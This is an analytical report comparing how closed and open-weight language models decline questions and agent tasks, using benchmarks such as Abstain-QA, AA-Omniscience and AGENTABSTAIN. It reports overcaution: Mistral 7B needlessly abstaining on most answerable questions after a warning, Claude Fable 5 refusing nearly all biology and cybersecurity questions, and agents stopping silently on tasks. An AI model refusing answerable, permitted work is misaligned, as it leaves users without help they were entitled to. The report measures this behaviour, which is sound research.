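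*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions to avoid the problem of interpreting replies. Its test, Abstain-QA, has 2,900 questions from three sources: facts about well-known and obscure subjects, school and university examinations, and the theory of Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India. Each question has five options, including "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of the questions, a plausible wrong option replaces the right one, so the model should abstain.

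With an ordinary prompt, closed models had both the highest and the lowest abstention rates on unanswerable questions. GPT-4 Turbo abstained most often in all three subject areas and GPT-3.5 Turbo least often, on only 0.6 per cent of the unanswerable music questions and 2.4 per cent of the unanswerable examination questions. The three open-weight models, all from Mistral, fell in between.

In a second version of the prompt, Madhusudhan and colleagues warned the models about the consequences of a wrong answer. The table shows how the warning affected their results on the examination questions. Needless abstentions are those on questions that had a right option, and are calculated from the published rates.

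| Model | Access | Correct abstentions | Needless abstentions | Correct, with warning | Needless, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 26% | 2% | 39% | 3% |
| GPT-4 32K | Closed | 17% | 1% | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 2% | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Open-weight | 19% | 5% | 40% | 9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Open-weight | 13% | 4% | 46% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | Open-weight | 19% | 9% | 71% | 57% |

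After the warning, Mistral 7B had by far the most correct abstentions, but it had become more cautious about nearly everything and also abstained on 57 per cent of the questions it could have answered from the list. GPT-4 Turbo was much more selective, making about as many correct abstentions as Mixtral 8x22B with only a third as many needless ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also increased correct abstentions for all six models on the examination and music questions.

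GPT-4's advantage here still doesn't prove that it was better at recognising its own ignorance, because the fifth option combines two different replies. A model that knows the capital of France can choose "none of the above" because Paris is missing, and a model that doesn't know can choose it because it is unsure. Both get credit when the right answer is missing. When the right answer is present, the test counts the fifth option as a failure, even if the model didn't know the answer. Knowledge, by contrast, improves the score on both halves of the test.

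## Closed and open-weight models since late 2025

Most of the current evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, which Jackson and colleagues have run on well over a hundred closed and open-weight models since November 2025. Each model takes the test once and may decline any question, so the results do not show whether it would have answered the declined questions correctly. But the test covers enough models to compare closed and open-weight ones that got the same share of questions right.

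### Questions, prompt and grading

A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the 6,000 questions from recent, authoritative publications. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested them on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough.

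The program also rewrote or discarded unclear questions. A draft question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law could have had many answers, so the program narrowed it to the Privy Council case of 2020. It dropped a question about how much copper a certain mine would produce at a given price because the question could not be made precise.

The prompt names the topic and asks for the answer without an explanation. It tells the model to be clear if it does not know the answer or needs more context or tools, because this is better than giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues describe this as an instruction to answer only if confident, but the prompt does not mention confidence.

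Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies in the original test. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades agreed with human grades more closely than those of three other models. A reply that admits ignorance and then offers a guess counts as declined, so adding such guesses neither raises nor lowers a model's score. For example, if a model says it does not know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grade is "not attempted", even though Ginet is the right answer.

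Chance has little effect on the results, since the net scores of a sample of models hardly varied over ten runs. The choice of questions is a more serious concern, because they are all in English and many of the sources are American or British. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-5 may have phrased questions in a way that suits OpenAI's models. Any resulting bias would probably favour closed models, because the leading ones are American and most of the leading open-weight ones are Chinese.

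### The first results

The three models with net scores above zero in the first results were all closed. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, at 26 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 48 per cent for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus.

An open-weight model was close behind them. Jackson and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 51 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, compared with 64 per cent for Grok 4 and 81 per cent for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Llama was less accurate than either, which lowers its hallucination rate for a given number of wrong answers, but it still gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5. Even if it had answered only 10 per cent of the questions correctly, it would have given about 46 wrong answers per hundred, compared with GPT-5's 49.

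Llama 3.1 405B also had a better net score than Moonshot's Kimi K2 models, which were open-weight too, but larger and newer. Hallucination rates differed widely among both closed and open-weight models from the start.

### Closed and open-weight models with the same accuracy

Hallucination rates are easiest to compare between models with the same accuracy. In March 2026, the ranking by Jackson and colleagues had 35 entries with accuracy between 25 and 35 per cent, about half of them closed. The averages below are calculated from each entry's published figures.

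| Group | Entries | Average accuracy | Average hallucination rate | Lowest and highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 18 | 29% | 80% | 34% and 95% |
| Closed | 17 | 28% | 74% | 39% and 93% |
| Closed, Claude only | 4 | 29% | 47% | 39% and 52% |
| Closed, without Claude | 13 | 28% | 82% | 61% and 93% |

The closed models' six-point advantage comes entirely from Claude. Without it, the closed models guessed slightly more often than the open-weight ones. Pan and colleagues' SimpleQA results show the same pattern, although with a different measure, the Refusal Index, and mostly different models.

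The averages are rough because several models appear more than once, with and without a reasoning phase. Even random refusals lower the rate, so a model with a lower rate at the same accuracy may be better at choosing which questions to decline, or it may know more and withhold some of what it knows.

The comparison also leaves out the most accurate models. In March no open-weight model got more than 35 per cent of the questions right, while the best closed model got 56 per cent. Hallucination rates among the closed models above 35 per cent accuracy ranged from 46 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort to 92 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, so high accuracy evidently did not make a closed model decline more often.

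### Changes from one model to the next

The largest difference in hallucination rate at equal accuracy was between two open-weight models from the Chinese developer Z AI. GLM-4.6, with reasoning, had an accuracy of 27 per cent and a hallucination rate of 95 per cent. The later GLM-5 had the same accuracy, to the nearest point, and a hallucination rate of 34 per cent.

Other developers made similar changes. The table shows right and wrong answers per hundred questions for four pairs of successive models, all with reasoning.

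| Earlier and later model | Access | Right | Wrong | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 56, then 55 | 40, then 22 | 58%, then 71% |
| GLM-4.7, GLM-5 | Open-weight | 29, then 27 | 64, then 25 | 31%, then 52% |
| Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 34, then 33 | 42, then 26 | 45%, then 56% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Closed | 38, then 44 | 32, then 45 | 54%, then 49% |

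In the first three pairs, the later model gave between 16 and 39 fewer wrong answers but only one or two fewer right ones. If the earlier models had instead declined extra questions at random until they answered as few as their successors, Gemini 3 Pro would have lost about 11 right answers per hundred questions, GLM-4.7 about 13 and Kimi K2.5 about 8. The later models may also have learned some new facts, in which case their refusals lost more right answers than the totals show. But the two open-weight developers achieved the same kind of improvement as Google at about the same time.

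MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, reduced its models' hallucination rate even faster. MiniMax-M2.5 had a rate of 89 per cent in March, and Artificial Analysis reported 34 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7 in April.

OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction. Per hundred questions, GPT-5.2 gave six more right answers and 13 more wrong ones than GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 had a higher reasoning setting in this comparison, but even at its medium setting it gave more wrong answers than GPT-5.1 (38 compared with 32), with almost the same accuracy.

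Reasoning settings can change a model's results as much as a new release does. Reasoning at maximum effort lowered the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 76 to 61 per cent. The model gave one more right answer per hundred questions and about nine fewer wrong ones. Reasoning raised Kimi K2.5's rate from 48 to 65 per cent because the model attempted many more questions. Its right answers rose from 23 to 34 per hundred questions and its wrong ones from 37 to 42. Most users would still prefer Kimi K2.5 with reasoning, since its net score rose from −14 to −8.

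### The gap in April 2026

At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) compared the three leading open-weight models with three leading closed ones on AA-Omniscience. The closed models had net scores of 20 to 33, and the open-weight models had −10 to 6.

A net score alone does not show whether a model leads because it gives more right answers or fewer wrong ones. Any two of the published measures are enough to work out both. If *A* is accuracy and *H* is the hallucination rate, both written as fractions, the net score divided by 100 is *A* − *H*(1 − *A*). Accuracy is therefore

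*A* = (net score ÷ 100 + *H*) ÷ (1 + *H*)

Claude Opus 4.7 had a net score of 26 and a hallucination rate of 36 per cent, so its accuracy must have been about 0.62 ÷ 1.36, or 46 per cent. The other rows use the same calculation, with further figures from Jackson and colleagues. The counts are per hundred questions and group the few partly right answers with the declined ones.

| Model | Access | Right | Wrong | Declined | Attempted accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
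|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 55 | 22 | 22 | 71% | 50% | +33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 46 | 20 | 35 | 70% | 36% | +26 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 57 | 37 | 6 | 61% | 86% | +20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 33 | 26 | 41 | 56% | 39% | +6 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Open-weight | 23 | 19 | 58 | 55% | 25% | +4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | – | – | – | – | – | −10 |

Opus 4.7's net score was 20 points higher than Kimi K2.6's, mostly because it gave more right answers. With the same accuracy but Kimi's hallucination rate of 39 per cent, Opus 4.7 would have scored about 24 instead of 26, so its lower hallucination rate accounts for about two of the 20 points.

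GPT-5.5 led Kimi K2.6 by 14 points because it gave 24 more right answers per hundred questions, even though it also gave more wrong ones (37 per hundred compared with 26). With Kimi's hallucination rate, GPT-5.5 would have scored about 40 instead of 20, the highest score in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a higher hallucination rate than Kimi, so its 27-point lead over Kimi comes from accuracy too.

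MiMo V2.5 Pro, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, had the lowest hallucination rate of the five models with a known rate. It declined more than half of the questions, and its answers were about as reliable as Kimi's. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of −10 could come from 30 right and 40 wrong answers or from 45 right and 55 wrong. According to Artificial Analysis, it hallucinated significantly more than the other two open-weight models, so guessing too often probably contributed to its low score.

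Accuracy does not measure knowledge alone, because a model can withhold facts that it knows. But GPT-5.5's lead is far more likely to come from knowing more of the answers than from other models' caution alone. GPT-5.5 answered nearly every question, so its 57 per cent accuracy is close to the most it could have got. To match it, Kimi K2.6 would have needed correct answers to 24 of the 41 questions it declined, or 59 per cent, which is higher than its 56 per cent on the questions it answered. MiMo V2.5 Pro would have needed 59 per cent on the questions it declined, compared with 55 per cent on those it answered.

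Kimi K2.6 would score higher than GPT-5.5 if the penalty for a wrong answer were raised above about 2.2 times the credit for a right one. But both models would then score below zero, and a model that declined every question would beat them.

Three months later, Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, matched Opus 4.7 in accuracy but gave more wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that it had a net score of 18 and an accuracy of 46 per cent. The next table compares it with four closed entries that had about the same accuracy on the original test.

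| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 46 | 28 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning | 46 | 32 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 46 | 33 | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 46 | 49 | 90% |

Kimi K3 gave about eight more wrong answers per hundred questions than Opus 4.7, which accounts for the whole difference between their net scores. But Kimi K3 gave fewer wrong answers than the other three closed entries, including Anthropic's best model from a few months earlier. This is evidence that one closed model was better at declining questions than one open-weight model with similar accuracy, but not that closed models are better in general.

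### The revised test and the position in December 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a harder version, AA-Omniscience v1.1. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published from the original set, then added new ones and corrected others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the replies.

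Because of these changes, scores and hallucination rates from the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on v1.1 because the company removed questions that many of them could answer. Removing these questions also changes which questions a model fails to answer correctly, which can affect its hallucination rate, and the new grader may judge some replies differently.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised test (v1.1) in December 2026, with an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67. Opus 4.7 had a net score of 26 on the original test in April. Since most models score lower on v1.1, Anthropic's models have probably improved by more than the 41 points between the two scores.

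Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4 per cent. Google's results have changed more than those of any other large developer. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 91 per cent on the original test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 50 per cent. The change of test makes the exact size of the latest fall uncertain, but the new questions and new grader seem unlikely to explain most of it.

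Gemini 4 Carbon is a leading general model, unlike the tiny models near the top of the same ranking. In October it took first place in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines tests of many abilities. Its hallucination rate is 4 per cent, so it gives at most four or five wrong answers per hundred questions. Artificial Analysis places three settings of Fable 5.2 above it on net score. The lowest of these scored 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy can't be higher than about 66 per cent.

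The choice between these two models depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, Fable 5.2 is better. If it loses nine times as many, Fable 5.2's 79 right and 12 wrong answers would give it a score of about −29, while a model that declined every question would score zero. With the same penalty, Gemini 4 Carbon would score above zero if it got more than about 29 per cent of the questions right.

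Artificial Analysis's overall index includes accuracy, with a weight of 10 per cent, and 100 per cent minus the hallucination rate, with a weight of 5 per cent, instead of the net score. As a result, a model like Fable 5.2 can lower its index by learning more. Suppose it gets 79 of a hundred questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9. If it then learns the answer to one of the 9, its accuracy rises by one point, which adds 0.10 to the index. But its hallucination rate, the share of questions it fails to answer correctly that it gets wrong rather than declines, rises from 57 per cent (12 out of 21) to 60 per cent (12 out of 20). That subtracts 0.14, so the index would be higher if the model still declined the question.

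No open-weight model is among the top three for net score or accuracy on v1.1. The strongest open-weight candidate in late 2026 is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which overtook Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 on Artificial Analysis' overall index at its launch in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported this result before Moonshot had published the model's weights. The index still included the original AA-Omniscience, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so the launch result does not measure how far the model is behind Fable 5.2 on the revised test.

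Fable 5.2's lead in December is weak evidence that it is better at declining, because it declines so few questions. Even if all its refusals were well chosen, they would cover at most 9 per cent of the test. About 87 per cent of its answers are right, mainly because it has learned so many facts.

### Tasks that an agent should not carry out

A second recent comparison, *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), concerns actions instead of facts. It tested 17 models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for a user, on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair is sound, and the other differs in a single detail that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification.

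In one pair, the user asks the agent to check that a policy document is the approved 2024 draft and then write a briefing about it. In the faulty version, the document is labelled 2024 but the official register lists 2025. Other tasks lack a necessary detail, contain contradictory instructions, depend on a broken tool or would have serious consequences if the agent acted without checking.

An agent that always refuses fails the sound task in every pair, and one that always acts fails the faulty task, so neither gets any pair right. The table compares the 11 closed models with the 6 open-weight ones. The figures for whole pairs are averages of the published results for each model.

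| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks carried out | About 80% | About 80% |
| Faulty tasks correctly declined | 62.4% | 53.1% |
| Both tasks in a pair handled correctly | 48% | 41% |
| Faulty tasks on which the agent stopped without explanation | 15.8% | 21.7% |

Closed models correctly declined faulty tasks about nine percentage points more often than open-weight models did, and succeeded equally often on sound tasks. The difference was largest when a tool failed (18 points), when a risk emerged during the work (15 points) and when an action had high stakes (14 points).

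This is better evidence for closed models than a higher refusal rate would be, but it does not completely rule out that they are more cautious. An agent can fail a sound task because it refuses without good reason or because it can't do the work. If closed models were more capable but also refused more sound tasks, the two effects could cancel out and give them the same success rate as open-weight models.

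Part of the gap between closed and open-weight models depends on how Liu and colleagues score agents that stop silently. An agent must say that it is declining or ask a question, and it fails the task if it merely stops without taking the harmful action. Open-weight models stopped silently more often, especially Kimi K2.5, which did so on 38 per cent of its faulty tasks. Counting silent stops as correct would shrink the gap from about nine points to roughly three. Stopping without explanation is still worse for the user, but the agent may have recognised the problem. When Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for silent stops, the ranking of individual models hardly changed.

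Claude again accounts for a large part of the closed models' lead. In pairs where a model had completed the sound task, closed models correctly declined the faulty task 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 52 per cent for open-weight models. Without the three Claude models, the closed average falls to 57 per cent, and the gap shrinks from about eight points to between four and five.

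The closed and open-weight groups also overlap. The open-weight models GLM-5 and GPT-OSS-120B handled 48 and 46 per cent of pairs correctly, more than GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, were closed and practically tied at 59 to 60 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out more of the sound tasks (91 per cent, against 77 for Opus), while Opus declined more of the faulty ones (79 per cent, against 65).

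The closed models ran in their own developers' agent software, while all the open-weight ones ran in a separate program, OpenClaw. This could have put the open-weight models at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues therefore switched the software for four models, and the gap remained.

In all of these tasks, the information that should stop the agent is in the instructions, the tools or the files. The agent only has to notice it and act on it, so the tasks don't test whether a model recognises that it has forgotten a fact. In the tasks where the problem appeared during the work, 74 per cent of failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign. A model can do well on these tasks and still guess when its memory fails. GPT-5.5 came fourth of the 17 models in the share of pairs it handled correctly, yet it declined only about 6 per cent of the questions on AA-Omniscience.

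## Why closed models appear better at declining

Publishing a model's weights does not change the answers it gives. Meta offered Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model in August 2026 and released an open-weight version, Muse Spark Open, in October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by a team at Meta, describes one difference in their training, the additional safety training that the open version had.

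If closed models do decline better, the cause must be something that tends to go with being closed. They may know more, have had different post-training, or run inside software that affects their replies. The way researchers choose and test models could also make closed models look better at declining than they are.

### Knowledge and size

The leading closed models know more facts, and the net score magnifies this advantage. If the hallucination rate stays the same, each extra point of accuracy adds more than one point to the net score, because more correct answers leave fewer questions to get wrong. Claude Opus 4.7's 13-point lead in accuracy over Kimi K2.6 therefore accounted for about 18 of the 20 points between their net scores in April 2026.

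If knowledge were the whole explanation, closed models would lead on accuracy and net score, but not over open-weight models that know as much. The results of March 2026 fit this, because closed models other than Claude guessed slightly more often than open-weight models with similar accuracy. Claude Fable 5's results also fit. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that it had a net score of 40, seven points above the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, mainly because it was more accurate. Accuracy rises strongly with size among open-weight models, so Artificial Analysis inferred that Fable 5 could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models.

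A model that knows more does not reliably decline when it should. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 53 per cent of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, 14 points more than the previous record. But its hallucination rate was 88 per cent, the same as for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Size does not determine the hallucination rate either. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) compares three open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B had a hallucination rate of 49 per cent, Meta's Muse Glimmer had 82 per cent, and Google's Gemma 4 31B had an even higher rate. The accuracy of Meta's model was similar to its peers', so its high rate was not due to a lack of knowledge. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Jackson and colleagues also found that two of Nvidia's open-weight models,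 with 9 and 49 billion parameters, had better net scores than other models of similar or larger size.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K3 had the same accuracy, so knowledge can't directly explain why Claude gave fewer wrong answers. It might still help indirectly, because a model trained on a lot of text about a subject may be better able to detect that it lacks a particular fact. But Cheang and colleagues found that the usual warning signs of an error were weaker for famous subjects, so familiarity can also make a wrong answer harder to catch.

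### Changes in post-training

Post-training can teach a model to decline by rewarding "I don't know" more than a wrong answer. If this is the main reason closed models appear better at declining, hallucination rates should be able to differ greatly between versions of a model with the same size and similar knowledge, and this should be possible in open-weight models too. Both predictions hold for the models in the table, which shows results on the original AA-Omniscience test.

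| Successive models | Access | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Time from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, K2.6 | Open-weight | 34%, 33% | 65%, 39% | 3 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | Closed | 53%, 53% | 88%, 50% | 3 months |
| Muse Spark 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | Closed | 45%, 41%, 38% | 73%, 38%, 28% | 4 months |

Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 share an architecture, according to Moonshot's model card for Kimi K2.6, and both have one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. An earlier model of the same size, Kimi K2 Thinking, had a hallucination rate of 74 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The rate fell by 35 percentage points over the three models without a change in size.

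Moonshot has not said what caused the fall. Its model card describes improvements in long coding tasks and in coordinating up to 300 copies of the model, but does not mention hallucination or abstention. Artificial Analysis noted that K2.6 used far more reasoning than K2.5, which could have contributed. However, turning on reasoning raised K2.5's hallucination rate, so more reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

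Longer reasoning is even less likely to explain the change in Gemini. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), the new model used only about 2 per cent more tokens than Gemini 3 Pro and cost the same per token. Its accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that its factual knowledge was about the same. A later version of the ranking revised Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate from 88 to 91 per cent, which makes little difference to the size of the fall.

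Google has disclosed as little as Moonshot about the cause. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), says that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the older model's card for its architecture and training data. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training methods as undisclosed. It mentions reinforcement learning on reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving, but this training would not obviously teach a model to decline a question when it cannot recall the answer.

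The model card makes it less likely that Gemini 3.1 Pro simply became more reluctant to answer in general. In Google's tests, the rate at which the model refused borderline requests it could safely have answered changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point between the two versions.

Muse Spark became more cautious over two updates. Its net score rose from 4 to 18 with version 1.1 and to 22 with version 1.2. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) attribute these gains to more abstention rather than higher accuracy. From version 1.0 to 1.2, wrong answers fell from about 40 to 17 per hundred questions, while right answers fell from 45 to 38.

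These refusals were far from random. Version 1.2 gave 38 right answers, whereas version 1.0 would have given only about 29 if it had declined questions at random until it gave as few answers as version 1.2. Artificial Analysis also published attempt rates of 95 per cent for version 1.0 and 67 per cent for version 1.2, which are higher than the counts of right and wrong answers imply. Many partly right answers could explain the difference. At those rates, random refusals would have left about 32 right answers, still well below 38.

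The fall in Muse Spark's accuracy is less certain. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported version 1.2's accuracy as 38 per cent in August and 45 per cent in September. That seven-point rise is as large as the fall from version 1.0 to version 1.2. The model's score on a test of banking tasks also rose, from 27 to 35 per cent, so probably either Artificial Analysis had changed its test setup or the model was running differently.

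Meta at least measures this behaviour. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* puts hallucination and calibration first among its main behavioural tests, ahead of honesty and flattery. The version 1.0 report also has a section on hallucination and calibration.

Post-training explains why models of the same size can differ so much, but not why closed models would be ahead. Moonshot achieved a large fall in an open-weight model, as did Z AI with GLM-5. Post-training would favour closed models only if their developers put more effort into abstention or had better methods. Anthropic may have done so, since its models account for most of the closed group's early lead. Model family also mattered more in the Refusal Index results than whether a model was open or closed.

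### The product around the model

People use a closed model through a product, which may screen questions before they reach the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes how this worked for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers checked each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts. Through the API, flagged prompts were refused unless the tester had chosen to have Opus 4.8 answer them.

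Blocked questions can make a model look better at declining. AA-Omniscience's grading instructions count any refusal or empty reply as "not attempted", regardless of the reason. For example, a model might get 60 of 100 questions right, get 20 wrong and decline 20. If a safety filter then blocked nine of those questions, five that the model had got right, two it had got wrong and two it had declined, the results would change to 55 right, 18 wrong and 27 not attempted.

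| | Right | Wrong | Declined or blocked | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| With the filter | 55 | 18 | 27 | 40% | 37 |

The filter has lowered the hallucination rate by ten points, although the model is no better at recognising what it doesn't know. The lower net score reflects the change more accurately, because the product now answers fewer questions correctly.

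How such refusals are counted can matter much more on other tests. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 56 per cent, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

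This effect did not inflate Fable 5's result on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis let Opus 4.8 answer the flagged questions, which made up about 9 per cent of the benchmark. If Opus 4.8's net score on those questions was 20 points lower than Fable 5's would have been, the overall net score fell by about two points. The published score therefore reflects both models' answers and may slightly understate what Fable 5 knows.

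Artificial Analysis also labels the current top three entries on the revised test, all settings of Claude Fable 5.2, as using the default fallback. Their scores are a fair guide to what a customer gets, but they cannot show how well a single set of weights declines questions it would get wrong.

A developer could also add hidden instructions that tell a model to be cautious. Outsiders can't rule this out for a closed model, even when they use its API. Such instructions could produce a low hallucination rate, but they mostly change how often a model declines, so they wouldn't easily explain why it is better at telling the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

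Open-weight models need safeguards built into their weights, so Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training to make it resist misuse without a surrounding system's guardrails. This could make the open version decline more factual questions than the closed one, because policy refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge partly overlap inside models. If so, the product around a closed model would hide some of the effect of safety training.

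These effects matter most for models with strict filters and for subjects such as biology. They are unlikely to explain a change as large as the 38-point fall from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, especially since Google found almost no change in unjustified refusals.

### Closed and open-weight models from the same developer

Some companies produce both closed and open-weight models. Comparing two models from the same company is the closest thing to an experiment, because it removes many differences in staff, data and methods. In two recent pairs, the closed model seems much better at declining.

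| Developer | Closed model | Hallucination rate | Open-weight model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 28% | Muse Glimmer | 82% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34% | Gemma 4 31B | Above 82% |

Artificial Analysis published its results for the two Meta models five days apart, in August 2026, so the date is not the cause. But Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), is much larger than Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion. Muse Glimmer's net score of −33 and hallucination rate of 82 per cent imply that it got about 27 per cent of the questions right and 60 per cent wrong.

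Muse Glimmer's size alone does not explain its guessing, because Qwen3.6 27B is slightly smaller and had a much lower hallucination rate. How Meta trained it may matter more. According to Meta's model card, which is included with *Optime 30B*, a copy of Muse Glimmer on Hugging Face, Meta distilled the model from Muse Spark, meaning it trained Muse Glimmer to imitate that larger model. Meta also built Muse Glimmer to work as an agent, according to the same card.

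Distillation could encourage guessing. Suppose Muse Spark correctly answers a question about an obscure battle, and Muse Glimmer learns to imitate the reply without retaining the fact. After many such examples, the smaller model could learn to give confident answers to questions that only the larger one can answer. This is a conjecture about Muse Glimmer, but if it is right, distilling a closed model would have the same effect.

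Gemma 4 31B, the open-weight model in the Google pair, behaves much like Google's older closed models, which had hallucination rates of 88 per cent. Google may have improved its methods for closed models first and not yet applied them to Gemma 4 31B. The two models in the pair are also hard to compare by size, because Google does not publish the size of its Flash-Lite models. Not all Gemma 4 models guess so often. The much smaller Gemma 4 E4B had a rate of 28 per cent in Liquid AI's tests, although results from separate runs are only roughly comparable.

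OpenAI's models show a different pattern. The closed o4-mini declined only 1 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, and the open-weight GPT-OSS models also guess readily. Jackson and colleagues single out GPT-OSS-120B for its high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, and The Decoder reports that the smallest GPT-OSS model did badly on both knowledge and reliability. These scores come from different tests, so they can't show which model declines better. But the closed GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, so the gap between two of OpenAI's small closed models is as large as the gap between the open and closed models in any of these pairs.

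Muse Spark Open and the closed Muse Spark 1.3 are a closer match. They have the same base model, according to PyTorch, so their pretraining was the same. They differ in post-training and in the software around them. Muse Spark 1.3 had an accuracy of 42 or 44 per cent in September, depending on its setting, compared with 45 per cent for Muse Spark 1.2, so versions 1.2 and 1.3 appear to know about the same amount.

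Muse Spark 1.2 had a hallucination rate of 28 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 on the same test. If Muse Spark Open has kept Muse Spark 1.2's rate, an open-weight model would have a lower rate than one of the best closed models of the previous spring, because a company trained it as a closed model and later published its weights.

### Selection and testing

Ren and colleagues compared OpenAI's leading models with two open-weight models of only 7 billion parameters. Such a difference in size can distort a comparison between closed and open-weight models, and so can a difference in release date. Meta kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed for ten weeks, and by the time it published the weights, Artificial Analysis had already tested Muse Spark 1.3. Anyone comparing Meta's best closed and open-weight models in September would therefore have compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Glimmer.

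The hallucination rates of the Kimi, Gemini and Muse Spark models fell by 26 to 45 points within three or four months. So if open-weight developers used the same methods as closed ones but applied them three months later, their models could look tens of points worse in any month's ranking.

A delay between closed and open-weight models does not explain every result. In April 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, had almost the same hallucination rate as Claude Opus 4.7. Kimi K3 came out three months after Opus 4.7 and had the same accuracy, but its hallucination rate was 15 points higher.

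The choice of questions can widen one model's lead in knowledge over another. Suppose a closed model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, while an open-weight model gets 40 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Both have a hallucination rate of 50 per cent. The testers then remove 30 questions that both models got right, to make the test harder.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Gap |
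|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Accuracy after | 43% | 14% | 29 points |
| Net score before | 40 | 10 | 30 points |
| Net score after | 14 | −29 | 43 points |
| Hallucination rate, before and after | 50% | 50% | None |

Removing questions that every model can answer exaggerates a closed model's lead in accuracy and net score. It doesn't change hallucination rates, which depend only on questions that a model did not get right. Artificial Analysis removed such questions when it revised AA-Omniscience in October. It may also have removed some that only the strongest models could answer, which would reduce the closed models' lead.

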